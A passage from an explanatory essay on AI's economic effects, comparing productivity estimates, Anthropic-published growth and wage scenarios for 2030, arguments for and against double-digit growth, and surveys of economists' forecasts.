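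Robots could do more of the laboratory work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories, says that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive. These technical and economic limits could shrink.

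Robots can't eliminate the waiting that some experiments require. Cells need time to grow, and a trial of a drug's effects after five years lasts at least five years. Better simulations might replace some experiments, but only after researchers have tested the simulations against real experiments. This waiting would slow progress even if no person worked in the laboratory, so it limits output without preserving jobs.

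About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expected AI to carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and about 64% expected it by 2035. Most worked in the life and health sciences, where physical limits matter a lot. They were also familiar with AI, which may have made them more optimistic than their colleagues.

### When customers want a person

Restrepo assumes that enough compute could make up for an AI therapist's lack of human touch. But some customers may be paying for a person's attention. If so, being a person is part of the task, and even a better AI couldn't do it.

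Psychologists have tested this preference by changing only who people think wrote a message. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the supportive messages, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a person. Participants gave lower ratings when they suspected that the person had used AI. An online therapist may therefore have to prove that AI isn't writing the replies.

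People also pay for human work in some products. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they just wanted the best-performing product.

These studies show that the preference exists, but not how many jobs it could support. Rating a message costs nothing, and paying a small premium for a gift is very different from paying many times the price of a machine for human care every week. Many customers have given up personal service when the alternative was cheaper or more convenient, as the decline of travel agencies shows. Chess players still attract audiences decades after computers overtook them, but very few people earn a living from playing.

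People might start by spending 10% of their income on services they want from a person. If everything else then becomes cheaper relative to human work, the size of that share will depend on how easily machine-made goods and services can replace them.

| σ between human services and everything else | Share of spending on human services if everything else becomes 10 times cheaper | If it becomes 100 times cheaper |
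|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

If people did no other paid work, these percentages would be roughly the labour share. Human services could therefore support most workers or almost none. The starting share of 10% is invented, and σ surely differs between services. For example, customers might let a machine give them a massage much sooner than they would let one lead a funeral.

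The table also leaves out the direct effect of higher incomes. In *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) found that rising incomes explain most of the shift from farming to manufacturing and services, more than changing prices do. This makes it plausible that richer people will want more services provided by people. But the data cover all kinds of services, including banking and telephone calls, where few customers care whether a person is involved.

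### When the law requires a person

Some laws reserve decisions for people even if AI would make them better:

- The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. There are exceptions, but in many of them the person affected can demand human intervention.
- In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional can deny insurance cover because a treatment isn't medically necessary.
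- A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may use it for administrative work.
- The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally requires two people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

Such rules can make someone answerable for a decision and give people a way to appeal. Professions may also support these rules to protect their own work.

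The number of jobs a rule preserves depends on what it makes people do. Suppose a pharmacist has to approve every medicine review, but AI prepares it so well that approval takes one minute instead of an hour. One pharmacist can then approve 60 times as many reviews. The rule keeps a person in the process, but AI does most of the work, and the one-minute check may catch very few mistakes. A rule that required a pharmacist to meet every patient for 20 minutes would preserve many more jobs, but it would also restrict output much more.

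Lawmakers can also relax requirements that a human do the work. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor, once doctors have checked the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no mistakes, Utah could be 95% confident that the AI's error rate in that class was below 1.2%. In this trial, the legal requirement is lifted once there is enough evidence, so it works more like a high capability threshold than a permanent limit.

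Other requirements may not depend on performance. A defendant might want a human judge even if studies showed that AI made fewer mistakes. But keeping a rule that requires humans becomes more expensive as machines get cheaper, and voters would have to decide whether it was still worth the cost.

### Which limits would slow total output?

A limit on one task can hold back the whole economy if other production depends on that task. If robots couldn't wire buildings or repair power lines, every new factory and data centre would have to wait for electricians. Such tasks are the most likely to be bottleneck work, meaning work without which output can't keep growing unhindered. By contrast, factories could keep running even if the number of live concerts never rose.

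Concerts and human care could still slow measured growth, because statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it. Suppose people spend 53% of their income on human services whose output doesn't grow, as in the table's most favourable case for workers. If everything else grew by 10% a year, total output would grow by only about 4.7%. The slowdown would reflect what people wanted to buy, and they could still get more of everything machines make each year.

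| Limit | Kind | Effect on total output | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks that other production needs | Technical and economic | Could hold back all growth | A lot, until robots are good and plentiful enough |
| Time that experiments take | Technical | Slows new discoveries | None by itself |
| Exceptions that machines can't handle | Technical and economic | Usually small | A few jobs per large fleet |
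| Customers who want a person | Choice | Lowers measured growth if σ is below 1 | Could be most paid work or very little |
| Laws that require a person | Choice | Depends on the task and the time required | From a signature to a full job |

Legal limits could matter most where they apply to building more machines. If the law required a human engineer to spend a month inspecting every new power plant, the number of engineers would limit how quickly a country could add electricity for AI. Another country could drop the rule and grow faster, so the limit would slow the growth of world output only if many countries kept it.

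## What economists expect if automation stays incomplete

If AI does many but not all tasks, economists can estimate its effect on output by adding up what firms save on the tasks it does. Two well-known estimates from 2024 differed by a factor of ten. Scenarios from September 2026 still ranged from 2.4% to 15.4% annual US growth in 2030.

### The simplest estimate

TFP gain ≈ share of all costs that AI affects × average cost saving

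If billing makes up 5% of a pharmacy's costs and AI cuts the cost of billing by 40%, the pharmacy's TFP rises by about 2%. The same rule, Hulten's theorem, applies to a whole economy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, doesn't appear in it because only the initial cost shares matter when changes are small.

Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), as did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel in a paper the same year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs they used.

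| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Share of all costs affected (the three rows above, multiplied) | 2.5% | 17.1% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single input explains the gap. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for each one, and the differences multiply.

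Both forecasts date from 2024 and cover ten years, but the cost savings are the input that later evidence has supported best so far. Field trials and data from leading firms, which Korinek and colleagues use for their scenarios, imply savings of about 26–36% per task. Acemoglu's 23% for the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate is weaker, because it comes from the computer-vision study behind Brookings' bakery example, which used costs that are now outdated. His 20% for the tasks AI could affect is at the low end of current ratings.

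But firms have been slow to use AI, even where it could help. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and assume that people used it about 10% of the time they did those tasks. With these numbers, the formula gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.3% so far. That is already almost half the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, so his estimate now looks too low.

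A gain of 0.3% would be very hard to see in national statistics. Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity still appears small. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to factors that predate generative AI.

The formula counts only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products, scientific discoveries, and the extra machines that firms build when machines become more useful.

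### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, adds those extra machines, along with unemployment and a small effect on research. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. It is part of the AI company Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people's expectations of how powerful AI will be. But the paper gives its equations and inputs, so others can check them.

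The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% work in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and the rest work in jobs such as construction and cleaning, which AI doesn't affect directly. Tasks are complements (σ = 0.5). Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it, how much it helps, and how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation.

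| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | up 1.6% | up 8.3% | up 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
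| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | up 0.7% | up 2.1% | up 9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | up 0.4% | down 0.3% | down 11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | up 1.1% | up 5.9% | up 33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues say these scenarios aren't predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Anthropic's web page explaining the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

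The scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, when people did about 1.4% of all work with AI (10% of 14%). To reach 30% by the start of 2030, that share would have to double about every ten months. In the modest scenario, it would double about every two and a half years.

GDP rises much more than TFP in these scenarios. In the extreme one, TFP is 13% higher than without AI and GDP is 32% higher, because firms have also built 56% more capital. At the model's ratio of capital to output, that is about $65 trillion of additional capital in less than four years, or two years' worth of US GDP. By comparison, the largest data-centre companies plan to raise their investment by $500 billion above its 2026 level, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more investment than historical saving rates would allow, but note that companies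 can build computing capacity within a year or two and raise the money worldwide. Cheaper chips would reduce the investment needed, but 15% growth by 2030 still looks very unlikely even if AI improves as fast as the scenario assumes.

In the model, faster research adds almost nothing by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model leaves out the possibility that research leads to more automation, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound. More than one reviewer thought the estimate might be too low.

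They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The median answers lead to an outcome close to the substantial scenario. But views varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

### Why some wages rise and others fall

When AI does only some tasks, it makes the people who do the others more valuable. For example, if AI speeds up building designs and permits, developers can start more projects, and they need more electricians. How much electricians gain depends on how many other people can become electricians. If output rises by a factor y and the number of workers in unaffected jobs by a factor n, their wage rises by the factor

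(y/n)^(1/σ)

The table uses the extreme scenario's 32% rise in output and a σ of 0.5.

| Workers in unaffected jobs | Their wage |
|---|---|
| No change | up 75% |
| Up 15%, as in the scenario | up 34% |
| Up 32% | no change |

Cognitive workers face the opposite problem, since they compete for fewer tasks. Even AI that only helps them can reduce the demand for their time. If σ is 0.5 and a tool makes workers 10% faster at a task, firms want only about 5% more of that task done, so they need about 5% fewer hours of work. Wages then have to fall for everyone to keep a job. If wages fall too slowly, firms lay people off instead, which is why unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9% in the extreme scenario.

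The gap between the two wages lasts only as long as people find it hard to switch groups. Normally, about 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it in the other group. The extreme scenario assumes that looking for work outside one's own group is only about a quarter as effective as usual. Once everyone has adjusted, the model has a single wage again, typically higher than without AI.

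The division into two groups is crude. It puts nurses and pharmacists in the cognitive group, although much of a nurse's work is physical. Anthropic's web page even mentions nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into. The wage figures are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to future pay in any one occupation.

The average wage can fall too. Automation increases the demand for machines, and if firms can't build them quickly, the owners of existing machines receive much of the gain. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is only about 2% higher than without AI, but it would be about 5.5% higher if firms could add any amount of capital at the usual cost. The supply of capital matters even more in the extreme scenario. If everyone stayed employed, the paper's equations imply that the average wage would be about 7% above its level without AI. If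 the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the wage would be about 14% below that level.

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows much larger but workers get a much smaller share of it, so total pay hardly changes. Income from capital rises by 81%, so nearly all the additional income goes to people who own capital. Someone who lives on an office salary and owns no shares would probably be worse off.

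Under full automation, the cost of the compute that could replace a worker limits what the worker can earn. An electrician's pay has no such limit as long as no machine can do the job. The large wage gains outside cognitive work could therefore shrink or disappear once robots became good and cheap enough.

### Why Moll and Imas doubt double-digit growth

The economist Benjamin Moll, who commented on the Anthropic paper, wrote *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) with Imas. They call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast. Their doubts are about the rest of the economy, since they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively.

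They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. This is a useful check on intuition, but it isn't evidence against fast growth, because unfamiliar outcomes can still happen.

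Standard economic theory allows growth to explode. Moll and Imas say that this would require five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending a lot on what AI automates.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

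Economists have good reason to doubt that automation will spread throughout the economy, at least for the next several years. Companies would have to build a very large number of robots to automate most physical work, and most firms still use AI little or not at all.

People may want things that AI can't make cheaper, such as personal care or land in a popular city, and spending on these could limit economic growth. Suppose half of all spending goes to products whose output grows by 2% a year. Output of the other half then has to grow by 18% for the total to grow by 10%. Because of Baumol's cost disease, that half would have to grow even faster in later years.

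The assumption about buyers is more debatable. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford, who argues that automation will shrink the economy because workers are also the customers. But the owners of capital gain the income that workers lose, and they can spend or invest it. Demand falls short only if they do neither. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income stays about the same, so the owners would have to buy most of the additional output.

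Investment could also collapse before AI delivers what investors expect. According to Econbrowser, the macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey named a fall in AI-related spending as the most likely cause of the next US recession. The most common forecast was that the recession would start in 2029 or later.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle criticises the Anthropic scenarios, like most economic studies of AI, for covering only what the economy can produce and not what people will want from the higher productivity. For comparison, she notes that broadband internet added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.

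Cyberattacks seem the least important of the five, unless they become routine. To take five percentage points off one year's growth, they would have to prevent about 18 days' worth of national production. Growth would rebound the following year if the attacks stopped.

The economy might grow very fast for a short period without explosive progress in technology generally. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% while the economy's general stock of ideas hardly grows faster than usual. However, Anthropic says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so AI research would still have to speed up.

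Listing five conditions can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But they probably aren't independent, because AI that could automate research might also help design better robots and defend against cyberattacks.

### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet money against explosive growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho bet William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen that US real GDP per person would not grow by 15% or more within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the highest earlier level of GDP per person, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count.

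MacAskill's side, which is betting on fast growth, has staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side. MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%, and gains if it is higher. It may well believe the chance is considerably higher, because it would win the money only when everyone was already much richer and the money mattered less to them.

The bet tests only the most extreme forecasts. If growth were 12% a year until 2033, Moll would win, even though that is far faster than he and Imas think reasonable. Moll and Ho would lose in the extreme Anthropic scenario, in which GDP per person would rise by about 16% in the year to January 2030.

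### The case for faster growth

Economic growth could reach double digits long before AI automates every task. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it has automated about 50–70%. These results assume that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61.

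The formulas for free tasks give similar results without Epoch AI's full model. Suppose 30% of tasks become free and nothing else changes except, in some cases, what the displaced workers do.

| σ | What displaced workers do | Total rise in output | Growth per year if it takes 5 years | If it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Move to other tasks | 2.5 times | 20% | 4.6% |
| 0.61 | Produce nothing else | 1.7 times | 12% | 2.8% |
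| 0.3 | Move to other tasks | 1.7 times | 11% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | Produce nothing else | 1.2 times | 3% | 0.8% |

The first row includes both Epoch AI's result and Moll and Imas's baseline. Both lead to an equally rich economy and differ only in how long it takes to get there. So people can agree about how much AI will eventually do and still disagree completely about growth in the 2030s.

The table is optimistic because the machines cost nothing. Growth would also slow down again unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

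Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain why growth might not slow down. Today, doubling the number of machines less than doubles output, because the number of workers stays the same. If AI can do the workers' jobs, firms can buy more AI as well as more machines, and the additional output pays for still more AI. New ideas then make both the machines and the AI more productive. They consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

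That conclusion is weaker than saying explosive growth is likely. It also depends on AI that can replace human labour broadly, which is close to full automation.

Besiroglu also appeals to history in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth. Growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. These examples show that an economy can change quickly enough for double-digit growth. But the countries catching up could copy existing technologies and ways of organising work, whereas firms adopting AI have to discover for themselves how to reorganise, which usually takes longer.

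The case for faster growth therefore gives strong reason to think double-digit growth is possible before full automation, but much weaker reason to expect it by the early 2030s, because people were doing so little work with AI in 2026. Conversable Economist reports that Charles Jones, who helped write the Anthropic scenarios, also expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

### What economists forecast

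The most detailed recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

Economists gave a 47% chance that AI would make moderate progress by 2030 and a 14% chance that it would make very rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which published a summary of the results. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the economists' forecasts for that case:

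| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, economists would expect far less growth than in the extreme Anthropic scenario, where people still do 70% of tasks without AI. Growth of 3.5% a year between 2030 and 2050 would make the economy only about a third larger than growth of 2% would. The CES formula gives the same result if tasks that make up half of all costs become free, σ is 0.3, and displaced workers produce nothing else. The economists' forecast seems too pessimistic for AI that can also do most physical work, unless firms adopt it very slowly or the tasks left to people are unusually hard to avoid.

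The survey's respondents disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable it would become. More capable AI models alone may therefore not bring their forecasts much closer together. They answered in May 2026 or earlier, before much of the year's progress in AI.

The Financial Times surveyed 94 economists for a report in October. According to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* ("The winners from AI growth may not be only China and the US"; 冷眸, 2026), 54% expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point or five, so the survey does little to settle the dispute between Moll and Imas and their critics.

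Economists have been bolder about what could happen. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham and signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that two days later it had almost 2,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson.

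ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the four-sentence statement's warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories mention both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They call for incentives, safeguards and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

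Acemoglu also signed the statement, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. His signature is consistent with his low forecast, because the statement covers only what AI "may" and "could" do. An economist who gives very rapid progress a 14% chance can expect 2.5% growth and still think governments should prepare for something much larger.
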